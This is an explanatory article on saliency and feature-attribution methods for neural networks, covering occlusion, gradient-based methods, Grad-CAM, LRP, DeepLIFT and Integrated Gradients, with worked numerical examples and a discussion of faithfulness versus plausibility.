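# Saliency methods for explaining neural network predictions: gradients, occlusion, and training on their results

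## What an attribution is and what it is meant to tell us

Saliency methods are techniques for explaining single predictions of a neural network. For one input and one output, such a method scores each part of the input (each pixel of a photograph, say, or each word of a text) by how much it mattered to that output. Most methods belong to one of two families. Gradient methods compute the scores from how steeply the output rises or falls as each part of the input changes. Removal methods hide parts of the input, run the network again and record how much the output changes. The methods are best known from image recognition, where one can draw the scores as a heatmap over the picture, but they also work on text and tables of measurements.

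### From a photograph to a list of scores

Suppose an image classifier outputs "pomeranian" for a photograph of a pomeranian and a ball, and someone asks which pixels mattered. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) studied this case in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, using a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They slid a grey square across the picture and recorded, at each position, the probability that the network assigned to the correct class. This procedure is called occlusion and is the simplest removal method. "Pomeranian" remained the most probable label for most positions of the square. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball was still in view, the top label became "tennis ball".

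The network receives the picture as 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers. An input feature is whichever unit of the input gets a score of its own: one of these numbers, a pixel, a patch of pixels or, in a text, a word. At the other end the network computes a raw score for every class, called the logit, and a last step (the softmax) turns the logits S into probabilities that sum to one:

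P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

A saliency method must explain either the logit or the probability of a class, and the two can behave differently. If a network with two classes gives them logits of 2 and 1, the first class has a probability of 0.73. A change to the image that lowers the second logit to 0 raises that probability to 0.88, although the first logit stays the same. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses logits because a method that explains the probability of a class can end up describing what counts against the other classes.

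The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input number. Each slope measures how steeply the logit changes as that number changes. If raising one pixel value by 0.01 raises the logit by 0.03, the slope for that pixel is about 3. The exact slope is the value this ratio approaches as the increase shrinks to zero. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes slopes for the network's weights during training, also computes the slopes for all the pixels in a single backward pass.

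An attribution is a list of scores, one per input feature, for how much each feature mattered to one output of a model. A saliency map displays these scores as an image over the input. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual colouring, with red for features that raise the chosen output and blue for features that lower it. Simonyan and colleagues instead took the absolute value of each gradient and kept the largest across a pixel's three colour channels, so their maps do not separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

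An attribution describes the model, which may be wrong about the world. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek, Wiegand and Müller, 2017) reports on a system for predicting pneumonia risk. The system had learned that asthma patients with heart problems were less likely to die of pneumonia than healthy people. This was true in the training data because most of these patients were under close medical supervision. A correct attribution for such a patient would show asthma lowering the predicted risk, but it would be dangerous to use that as medical advice.

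### Three questions behind one heatmap

The brightness of a pixel on a heatmap can represent sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if that pixel changed by a tiny amount. It can also represent a removal effect, which is how much the output would change if the pixel were removed, or a share, which is the portion of the output assigned to the pixel when the whole output is divided among the input pixels.

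Ancona and colleagues give the example of a linear model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums in two investments. The investor has put 100,000 dollars into x₁ and 1,000 into x₂, so the prediction is 115,000. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an additional dollar should go into x₂. Yet x₁ accounts for 105,000 dollars of the predicted capital and x₂ for only 10,000. Both rankings are correct, though opposite, because the slopes measure how much another dollar would add to the prediction, while the contributions measure how much of the prediction comes from the money already in each investment.

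In that model the removal effect equals the share, because a linear model adds up its inputs. This stops being true once features interact. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the product x₁·x₂ with both inputs at 1. Setting either input to zero takes the output from 1 to 0, so each has a removal effect of 1, and the two effects add up to twice the output. Shares have to add up to the output, so each input gets one half. When two inputs are redundant, the removal effects can instead add up to less than the output. Let the output be x₁ + x₂, capped at 1, with both inputs again at 1. Removing either input or changing it slightly leaves the output at 1, even though the output comes from the two together.

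| Model and input (zero stands for "absent") | Sensitivity | Removal effect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂ at (100,000, 1,000) | 1.05 and 10 | 105,000 and 10,000 | 105,000 and 10,000 |
| x₁·x₂ at (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |

Photographs are highly redundant, so the capped sum is probably the most instructive row. In The Gradient's *A Visual History of Interpretation for Image Recognition*, blacking out the most influential cell of a three-by-three grid over a photograph of a doberman cut the classifier's confidence from 95% to 67%. If the same picture is divided into very small regions, hiding any one of them may make little difference, because the neighbouring regions still show the dog.

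Sensitivity and share also differ on images. For a network that detects cars, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, contrast the question "what makes this image more/less a car?" with "what makes this image a car?" Slopes address the first question. Samek and colleagues give the example of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. Changing the flower pixels in the right way would uncover more of the bird and probably raise the score for "rooster", so a map of slopes can highlight the flowers, though nobody would call them evidence of a rooster. They present this as a weakness of slope maps, and it is one for a reader who wants shares, but the map is correct as a description of sensitivity.

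Removal effects and shares depend on what counts as "absent", since the network must receive some number in every position. The reference input that represents absence is called the baseline, and is often a black image or all zeros. Changing the baseline can completely change the scores. In the product example, moving it from (0, 0) to (1, 0) replaces the equal shares with 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂.

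### Faithfulness and plausibility

Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* shows how hard it can be to judge whether a saliency map is right. A network classified a photograph of a dog beside a book as "greyhound". A plain gradient map marked the dog and some areas around the book, and so did SmoothGrad, which averages such maps over noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at an inner layer of the network, marked only the area of the book. Grad-CAM may have failed, or the book may have influenced the output, in which case the odd-looking map is the informative one.

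An explanation can be judged by its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, or by its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what drove the model's output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for keeping these two standards strictly apart.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other an older type of model based on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of image patches. Both recognised horses well. Heatmaps for the neural network marked the horse and rider, but the heatmap for a horse picture classified by the Fisher-vector model was brightest on a small tag in the lower left corner that named the photograph's source.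 About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, which nobody had noticed before.

The researchers then tested what the heatmap suggested. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures weakened the Fisher-vector model's decision considerably but left the neural network's almost unchanged. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari switched the Fisher-vector model's answer from "car" to "horse". For this model, a heatmap that highlighted the horse would have been plausible but unfaithful, while the strange-looking one was faithful in showing that the model relied on the tag. The evidence for this comes from editing the images, since the heatmap alone supplied only a good hypothesis.

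Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They extend the warning to studies of whether explanations help users, using an invented system as an example. The system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the better-looking explanations and so make better decisions, even though the highlighting is unrelated to how the model works. Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but false explanation of how the model reached it.

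They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, rather than requiring perfection. An explanation compresses the model's computation and therefore loses information, so a determined critic can always find inputs where the two diverge. A score that answers one question faithfully can also mislead when it is used to answer another. A gradient is, by definition, exactly faithful about slopes, and the flowers in front of the rooster become an error only when someone takes them for the network's reasons.

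### Where the methods came from

Researchers used sensitivity analysis, which measures how a model's output responds to its inputs, in medical diagnosis and ecological modelling before anyone applied it to photographs. Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) described an early "saliency map" for neural networks in *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps*. They trained networks on sets of 64 brain scans and asked which locations in the brain the networks used. They defined a location's saliency as the change in training error after removing it from the input. This measure summarised a model over its whole training set, whereas an attribution in the present sense concerns a single prediction.

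Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) made the step to single predictions explicit in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, where they defined the explanation of a prediction as the gradient of the class probability at that input. When they tried this on a classifier of chemicals that cause mutations, the gradients picked out groups of atoms that chemists already knew to be toxic. The gradients also showed that one of these groups, the epoxides, lacks its usual effect in steroids, an exception chemists had first discussed in 1983. Baehrens and colleagues also mention precursors to removal methods, including work from 1992 that measured the effect of omitting one piece of evidence from a probabilistic expert system, and work from 2008 that replaced features with neutral values to avoid retraining a classifier without them.

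Researchers applied both approaches to large image networks in 2013. Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of a picture with a grey square to find out whether a network locates the object or uses its surroundings. Simonyan and colleagues computed gradient maps for a network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. Bau (2024) points out in *Salience Maps* that occlusion takes hundreds of runs of the network for one picture. A gradient map is faster because it takes one backward pass.

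Simonyan and colleagues also turned their maps into object outlines and entered a competition for locating objects. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on location labels that their method did not use. This result is decent evidence that the bright pixels tend to lie on the object, but much weaker evidence that those pixels drove the classification, because a map can highlight the object for other reasons.

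### What people use attributions for

The best-known use of attributions is to find shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the intended task. Researchers often call a model that depends on shortcuts a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to its questioners' facial expressions (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024). Besides the tagged horses, *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a classifier that recognised boats by the water and trains by the rails. Test accuracy does not reveal this reliance on shortcuts when the test pictures contain the same cues.

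Inspecting heatmaps one at a time can also miss shortcuts. The neural network that passed the horse test in the study by Lapuschkin and colleagues recognised some aeroplanes by the padding that the researchers had added at the image borders to make the pictures square. They overlooked this when they went through the heatmaps by hand, and found it only after an algorithm had sorted the maps into clusters.

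In medicine, people hope attributions will let a specialist check whether a model uses sensible parts of a scan. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) applied a removal method to a classifier of brain scans from HIV patients with neurodegenerative disease. With language models, the features are the words of the prompt and the output is the model's score for a word of its answer. An attribution therefore traces the answer back to the parts of the prompt that influenced it. Bau points to the software library Inseq for this.

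Attributions can also be used in training. Simonyan and colleagues ended their paper with a plan to build saliency maps into the learning process. One way is to train a network until its attributions match a target, such as a doctor's outline of a tumour. Another is to compute attribution scores for one model and use them as labels to train a second model. The distinction between the three questions matters here because a model trained on slopes learns to predict slopes, even if its developers think the labels mean something else.

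## How gradient methods compute their scores

A network with a single input is enough to show what can go wrong with slopes. Write ReLU(z) for max(0, z), the function that many image networks apply to the output of each layer, and let

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function f(x) = min(1, x) rises from 0 to 1 as x does, then stays at 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) compares its output at x = 2 with its output at a baseline of 0. The outputs differ by 1, and only x can account for the difference, yet the slope at x = 2 is 0. Researchers call this saturation. Replacing x with x₁ + x₂ gives the capped sum min(1, x₁ + x₂), whose slope is zero for both inputs when their sum exceeds 1. Most gradient methods are designed to fix either saturation or the speckled look of slope maps, and f is a convenient test for all of them.

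### The raw gradient and gradient times input

Simonyan and colleagues arrived at the raw gradient by way of linear models. If the logit of class c were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

The weights w are the slopes of the linear approximation, which is only good near I₀. An image without the object lies far from I₀, so w can be a poor guide to the difference in output between the two images. For the maps in their paper, Simonyan and colleagues averaged the results from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph.

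Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of its input:

φ_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

Gradient times input takes one backward pass, like the raw gradient. In a linear model, the product w_i·x_i is exactly what input i adds to the output, so the method returns the correct shares for the investor with two investments. It also gives the correct shares for a ReLU network without biases, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, so the slopes stay the same from zero to x, and the products add up to f(x). Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, cite a proof that gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline give identical scores for such networks.

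Most networks have biases, and f has one in each layer. At x = 2, gradient times input gives 2 × 0 = 0. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a second fault that biases cause. The unit ReLU(x − 10) outputs 0 until x exceeds 10. At x = 10.01 its output is 0.01, but gradient times input assigns 10.01 to x and −10 to the bias. Just below the threshold, the score for x is 0, so a negligible change in x changes its score by about 10.

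Multiplying by the input can also carry edges from the photograph into the map even if the slopes contain none, which makes the map look sharper than the slopes are. A pixel with the value 0 always scores 0. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If 0 encodes black, the map can never highlight the ball. As Shrikumar and colleagues point out, the multiplication amounts to choosing a zero baseline, whether or not the user meant to.

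### SmoothGrad

Raw gradient maps of photographs look speckled, with bright pixels scattered far from the object. Smilkov and colleagues allow that the network may depend on those pixels, but they prefer the explanation that slopes fluctuate with tiny changes to the image. They altered a photograph with noise too faint for a person to notice, then moved in small steps from the original to the noisy version. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the slopes for the three colour values of a single pixel changed considerably, even compared with the largest slope in the map.

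SmoothGrad averages the slopes over n noisy copies of the input:

φ(x) = (1/n) · Σ_k ∇f(x + ε_k), with each ε_k drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

SmoothGrad averages the gradients from n noisy copies of the image, so it needs n backward passes. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and that the maps changed little beyond 50 copies.

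The average has an exact meaning. Define a smoothed model whose output at x is the mean output of f over noisy copies of x:

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)]

Under mild conditions on f, averaging and taking the gradient can be done in either order, so ∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)]. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) gives a proof for bounded models. With enough noisy copies of the input, a SmoothGrad map is therefore the plain gradient map of f_σ, a blurred version of the model.

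This holds only if the slopes are averaged with their signs. Sarpong and Commey define SmoothGrad as the average of the slopes' absolute values, and they note that this version is not the gradient of any smoothed model. Suppose a pixel's slope is +1 in half of the noisy copies and −1 in the other half. The signed average is 0, and the smoothed model does not respond to that pixel. The average of the absolute values is 1, so the pixel gets a high score because its slope is large and erratic. Two papers that report "SmoothGrad" may therefore have measured different things.

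*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) disputes that the method merely cleans up the gradient. If the slope M(x) is itself a smooth function of a single input, the average is approximately

M(x) + (σ²/2)·M″(x) + (σ⁴/8)·M⁗(x) + …

so SmoothGrad adds information about the curvature of the slope. A relative called VarGrad takes the variance of the slopes instead of their mean. The same paper shows that its result does not depend on the gradient at x at all, only on how the gradient changes nearby. For a linear model VarGrad gives every feature a score of zero, however large its weight. Both theorems assume a model with several derivatives, which a ReLU network lacks at its kinks.

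SmoothGrad does little to fix saturation. With x = 2 and σ = 0.3, only about one noisy copy in 2,300 falls below 1, where the slope is 1, so the average slope is about 0.0004. The evidence for it is also mostly visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images and judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of the raw gradient and Integrated Gradients, which is a finding about plausibility.

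### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Changing the backward pass can also give cleaner maps. Backpropagation starts with a signal at the output and carries it back through the layers. At each ReLU, it passes the signal on if the unit's input was positive in the forward pass and otherwise replaces it with zero. Deconvolution, which Zeiler and Fergus developed, ignores the unit's input and replaces the signal with zero if the signal is negative. Simonyan and colleagues showed that it otherwise matches the ordinary gradient. Guided backpropagation passes the signal on only if both the unit's input and the signal are positive. The table shows the result of each method for a signal of 5 or −5.

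| Input to the ReLU in the forward pass | Signal arriving in the backward pass | Gradient passes on | Deconvolution passes on | Guided backpropagation passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| −2 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation still take one backward pass, but their scores are no longer slopes. For f at x = 0.5, below the point of saturation, the true slope is 1. Since f subtracts the output of its ReLU, the signal that reaches the ReLU on the backward pass is −1. Both methods discard this negative signal and give x a score of 0, although raising x raises the output. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that discarding negative signals can hide inputs that lower the output. It can also hide an input that, like x in f, raises the output by reducing an amount that is subtracted from it.

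In the comparison by Smilkov and colleagues, guided backpropagation produced the sharpest maps but often failed on objects against a uniform background. It also seemed the worst at separating the evidence for two objects in the same picture. The sharp detail may not reflect what a network has learned, since guided backpropagation produces similar maps for networks with random weights.

### Grad-CAM

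Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, gives up on pixels and works at the last convolutional layer. Such a layer consists of channels. Each channel is a coarse grid of activations recording where in the picture a certain pattern occurs. Let A^k_{ij} be the activation of channel k at position (i, j), and Z the number of positions. Grad-CAM first gives each channel a weight, the average slope of the logit with respect to its activations, and then adds up the weighted channels:

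w_k = (1/Z) · Σ_{ij} ∂S_c/∂A^k_{ij}

map_{ij} = ReLU(Σ_k w_k · A^k_{ij})

Suppose two channels have weights 0.5 and −0.2. Where their activations are 4 and 1, the map shows 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. Where the activations are 1 and 5, the sum is −0.5 and the map shows 0. Software then enlarges the map to the size of the photograph.

Grad-CAM takes little computation because the backward pass can stop at the chosen layer, and its maps are smooth because the grid is coarse. They show regions, and their values do not add up to the output. Averaging the slopes can also cause errors. If a channel is equally active in two places, with a slope of +1 in one and −1 in the other, its weight is 0 and it disappears from the map, though both places affect the logit. Sarpong and Commey describe a later variant, HiResCAM, that avoids this error by multiplying each activation by its own slope. Multiplying a Grad-CAM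 map by a guided backpropagation map gives a finer map, but, as Shrikumar and colleagues note, this brings back the problem of discarded negative signals.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The methods so far measure slopes and then try to turn them into something more useful. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and divides it up. The output neuron gets a relevance equal to f(x). Every neuron then distributes its relevance over its inputs in proportion to what each contributed, layer by layer, until all of it has reached the pixels or a bias. If neuron i has activation x_i and the weight w_ij connects it to neuron j, its contribution to j is z_ij = x_i·w_ij, and

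R_i = Σ_j [z_ij / (Σ_k z_kj + b_j)] · R_j

where b_j is the bias of neuron j. In practice one adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator, which would otherwise cause trouble when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. This version goes by the name ε-LRP and takes one backward pass.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes another rule, the αβ-rule, which scales the positive contributions by α and the negative ones by β, with α − β = 1 so that the total stays the same. Take a neuron with relevance 3 and two inputs that contributed 4 and −1. The ε-rule passes down 4 and −1 (ignoring ε itself). The αβ-rule passes down 6 and −3 with α = 2 and β = 1, or 3 and 0 with α = 1 and β = 0. All three pairs add up to 3, so conservation alone doesn't determine which rule to use. Sarpong and Commey note that practitioners often use different rules for different layers.

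ε-LRP looks unlike a gradient method, but Ancona and colleagues proved that it is one. It equals gradient times input if one replaces the slope of every nonlinearity by the ratio of its output to its input. For a ReLU this ratio is 1 when the input is positive and 0 when it is negative, the same as the slope. In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, ε-LRP and gradient times input are therefore the same method, and they fail on the same function. At x = 2 the ReLU in f outputs 0, the final sum consists entirely of its bias of 1, and the bias absorbs all the relevance.

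The two methods differ with other nonlinearities, and ε-LRP often does worse. The sigmoid function is 0.5 at zero, so for an input of 0.01 the ratio of output to input is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP produced no meaningful attributions for networks with sigmoid units and suspected that such large ratios were the reason.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues' method, uses differences in activation instead of slopes. It runs the network once on the baseline and once on the input, and records how much each neuron's activation differs between the two runs. For a nonlinearity with a single input, the Rescale rule divides the difference in output by the difference in input. The result, called a multiplier, is the nonlinearity's average slope between the two input values. Multipliers combine from layer to layer by a chain rule like the one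 for slopes, so one backward pass computes them for all the input features.

For f with the baseline 0 and x = 2, the steps are as follows.

1. The quantity 1 − x falls from 1 to −1, a difference of −2 for a difference of 2 in x, so its multiplier is −1.
2. The ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0 while its input falls by 2, so its multiplier is ½.
3. The output f rises by 1 while the ReLU's output falls by 1, so the last multiplier is −1.

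The product is ½. Multiplying it by the difference of 2 in x gives a score of 1, which equals the change in f. DeepLIFT also removes the jump in the score at a threshold. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.01, it assigns x a score of 0.01, which is the whole output.

The Rescale rule can still hide relevant inputs. When a ReLU network computes min(x₁, x₂), the rule assigns the whole output to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore proposed another rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately.

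A more basic difficulty is that average slopes do not combine as neatly as exact ones. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that compute the same function:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Both networks output 1 at the input (3, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), the Rescale rule assigns the two inputs scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. The networks give the same output for every input, so the scores differ only because the function is written differently in each.

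Multiplication also causes problems for DeepLIFT. Ancona and colleagues consider ReLU(x₁ − 1)·ReLU(x₂). At (2, 1), with a zero baseline, the output is 1, but their formulation of DeepLIFT gives each input a score of 1, so the scores add up to 2. Gated recurrent networks multiply activations, and Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT departed from Integrated Gradients on these networks and gave no meaningful results. On simpler networks, it was usually a good approximation of Integrated Gradients.

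### Integrated Gradients and completeness

Integrated Gradients uses exact slopes but takes them at many points between the baseline x′ and the input x:

φ_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope along the straight line between them. Multiplying this slope by the change in feature i from baseline to input gives the feature's share of the output.

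For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the point on the line at α is 2α. The slope is 1 while 2α is below 1, which is the first half of the line, and 0 in the second half. The average slope is ½, and the score is

(2 − 0) · ½ = 1 = f(2) − f(0)

The slope at the input is still 0, but the slopes at earlier points reflect the rise in the output. The same calculation gives the equal shares of ½ in the earlier table. For the product x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), the slope for each input at α is α, which averages ½. For the capped sum, the slope is 1 until α = ½ and 0 afterwards, which also averages ½.

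That the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) is the property called completeness, and the proof is short. Let g(α) be the output at the point α of the line:

g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′))

As α increases, feature i moves at the constant speed x_i − x′_i. By the chain rule, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum over all features of slope times speed:

g′(α) = Σ_i ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) · (x_i − x′_i)

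The fundamental theorem of calculus says that adding up a rate of change gives the total change, so

f(x) − f(x′) = g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα

Integrating the sum for g′(α) term by term gives one Integrated Gradients score per feature, so Σ_i φ_i = f(x) − f(x′). This also holds for a ReLU network as long as the line crosses its kinks at isolated points, because single points do not affect an integral.

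A computer has to replace the integral with an average over m points. Each point requires a backward pass, so the method takes m times as much computation as a raw gradient. For the saturated function, five evenly spaced points (x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2) give slopes of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 and a score of 0.8, and 25 points give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the correct total. They recommend comparing this sum with f(x) − f(x′) and adding points if the two disagree. This check catches numerical errors, but it cannot show whether the total is divided correctly among the features, because completeness concerns only the sum.

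Scores that add up can be totalled for a group of features. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target. For one molecule, pairs of atoms with a bond between them accounted for 46% of the predicted score and all other pairs for −3%. The scores also revealed a design error in a related network. Several atoms had identical scores despite being bonded to different neighbours, because the network never fully combined the information about atoms with the information about pairs.

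### Other paths from baseline to input

Nothing in the proof of completeness requires a straight line. Let γ(α) be any smooth path from the baseline to the input, and replace the constant speed of each feature with its speed along that path:

φ_i = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (γ(α)) · γ_i′(α) dα

The same two steps show that these scores also add up to f(x) − f(x′), but the individual scores can change completely with the path. For x₁·x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the straight line gives each input a score of ½. If x₁ moves from 0 to 1 first, x₂ is still 0, so the output stays at 0 and x₁ gets a score of 0. When x₂ then moves, the slope is 1, so x₂ gets a score of 1, the entire change in output. Moving x₂ first reverses the scores. Whether the straight line should be preferred depends on the axioms.

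In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues designed a path to reduce speckle. They observed that along the straight line the slopes can be large even where the output hardly changes, because they point mostly in directions that the path does not follow. In principle their effects on the scores cancel, but in practice many irrelevant pixels get nonzero scores. Guided Integrated Gradients therefore computes the slopes before each step and moves only the 10% of unfinished pixels with the smallest absolute slopes towards their final values. The number of backward passes is of the same order as for the straight line, but each step depends on the previous one, so the points for one image cannot be processed in parallel.

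Kapishnikov and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with its guided version on round trips from an image through two random points and back. They define the true attribution as the average over all possible paths. For a round trip, this average is zero for every pixel because each path has a reverse that cancels it. Over 10,000 such trips on an Inception network, the mean squared error was about 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ for Integrated Gradients and 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ for the guided version. The guided path therefore collects less stray attribution under this definition, though true attribution could be defined differently.

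They also measured how well the scores separate the pixels that human annotators had marked from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On photographs, again with an Inception network, the guided path raised this figure from 0.655 to 0.712. On retinal scans it lowered the figure from 0.833 to 0.619, but forcing the path to return to the straight line at 20 points raised it to 0.863. Agreement with human markings measures plausibility. The reversal on the scans suggests that a path tuned on photographs may not suit other images.

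Blur Integrated Gradients replaces fading with blurring. Its path starts from a version of the photograph so blurred that only the average colour remains and gradually brings it into focus. Each pixel's score adds up the slope times the change in that pixel as the amount of blur s falls to zero:

φ(p) = ∫_{s=∞}^{0} ∂f/∂L(p, s) · ∂L(p, s)/∂s ds

where L(p, s) is the value of pixel p in the photograph with blur s. The scores are complete, but their total is the output for the photograph minus the output for the blurred version. It will generally differ from the total for a black baseline, so one cannot compare the two sets of scores as different divisions of the same quantity.

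A 2026 method keeps both endpoints of the straight line and changes only the order in which the picture appears. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, take the difference between input and baseline as a grid of numbers and apply a singular value decomposition. This writes the grid as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength σ_i, from the strongest (roughly, the large shapes) to the weakest (fine texture and noise). The path fades the patterns in one after another:

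γ(α) = x′ + Σ_i h_i(α)·σ_i·u_i·v_iᵀ

Here u_i·v_iᵀ is the i-th pattern and h_i rises from 0 to 1. At the recommended setting, the strongest pattern fades in between α = 0 and 0.4, a pattern half as strong between 0.3 and 0.7, and the weakest between about 0.6 and 1. The method decomposes each image once and otherwise takes as much computation as Integrated Gradients.

Kim and colleagues prove that, for a given number of patterns, the strongest ones reproduce the difference with the smallest squared error. They say that this justifies the order of the patterns but does not guarantee a faithful attribution. That seems right, because the proof involves only the image and not the model.

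A method can also change the features' shares without changing the path. Wang and colleagues describe a method called IDGI, which divides the change in output at each step among the features in proportion to their squared slopes. The shares still add up to the correct total. But for the investor's capital of 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, the squared slopes are about 1.1 and 100, so IDGI would assign nearly 114,000 of the 115,000 dollars to the investment that contributed 10,000. A method can therefore come with a proof of completeness and cleaner pictures and still give misleading scores.

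### Word vectors and attention

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector of numbers, and there is one slope for each number. Researchers usually score a word by multiplying each slope by the difference between the number and its baseline, then adding the products. If the vector is (0.5, −1, 2), the baseline is zero and the slopes are (2, 1, −0.5), the products are 1, −1 and −1, and the word scores −1. Some researchers instead use the length of the vector of slopes, here about 2.3, which measures sensitivity and has no sign. Each word of the answer needs its own attribution.

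Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to word vectors in a model that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. The scores highlighted familiar cues, such as "how many" for a number, but also showed that the name "charles" pushed the model towards a yes/no answer. In a translation system, most of the score for the German word "morgen" went to the English word "morning". That network was so nonlinear that they needed 100 to 1,000 points on the line from the baseline to the input.

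Modern language models are transformers, which pass information between words by means of attention. At each position, an attention head computes a weight for every word it can draw on and outputs the weighted sum of their value vectors:

output_t = Σ_k A_tk · v_k

Sarpong and Commey summarise one objection to reading the weights A_tk as an attribution: quite different weights can lead to nearly the same prediction. The weights also leave out the value vectors. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and values of 2 and 10, the two words contribute 1.8 and 1, even though the first word's weight is nine times the second's.

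Attention and layer normalisation both cause problems for relevance propagation in a transformer. The relevance rules assume fixed weights, but attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread, so (1, 3) and (2, 6) both become (−1, 1). Since scaling the input doesn't change the output, the products of slope and input for this layer add up to zero, whatever the output is.

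*Playing the Network Backward* describes a family of rules that treat the attention weights and the normalisation statistics as constants from the forward pass. This leaves a linear map from values to outputs, through which relevance can flow. The resulting scores do not account for how the attention weights were computed, so a word that directed attention to another word but contributed little through its own value vector gets little credit. A method called AttnLRP also propagates relevance through the calculation of the weights. The choice noticeably affects the maps. In an experiment with an image transformer, *Playing the Network Backward* reports a score of 0.711 for how well relevance fell on the object when it flowed only through the values, and 0.624 when the ordinary gradient flowed through the whole attention block.

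### Hidden activations

The same arithmetic works inside the network. Conductance, a method that Sarpong and Commey describe, moves the input along the straight line from the baseline and tracks a hidden neuron with activation h:

Cond_h = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂h · (dh/dα) dα

A neuron's conductance is the sum, over all steps, of the output's slope with respect to the neuron times the neuron's change at that step. If the output depends on the input only through one layer, the conductances of that layer's neurons add up to f(x) − f(x′), by the same two-step argument as before.

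Researchers who study language models often want to know which attention heads or neurons account for a difference between two prompts. In activation patching, they copy one activation from the run on the second prompt into the run on the first and record how the output changes. This takes a new run for every component. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the components from two forward passes and one backward pass:

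change in f ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂f/∂a

Here a is the activation in the first run, a′ the activation in the second, and the slope comes from the first run. The formula is gradient times input, with the difference between the two activations replacing the input.

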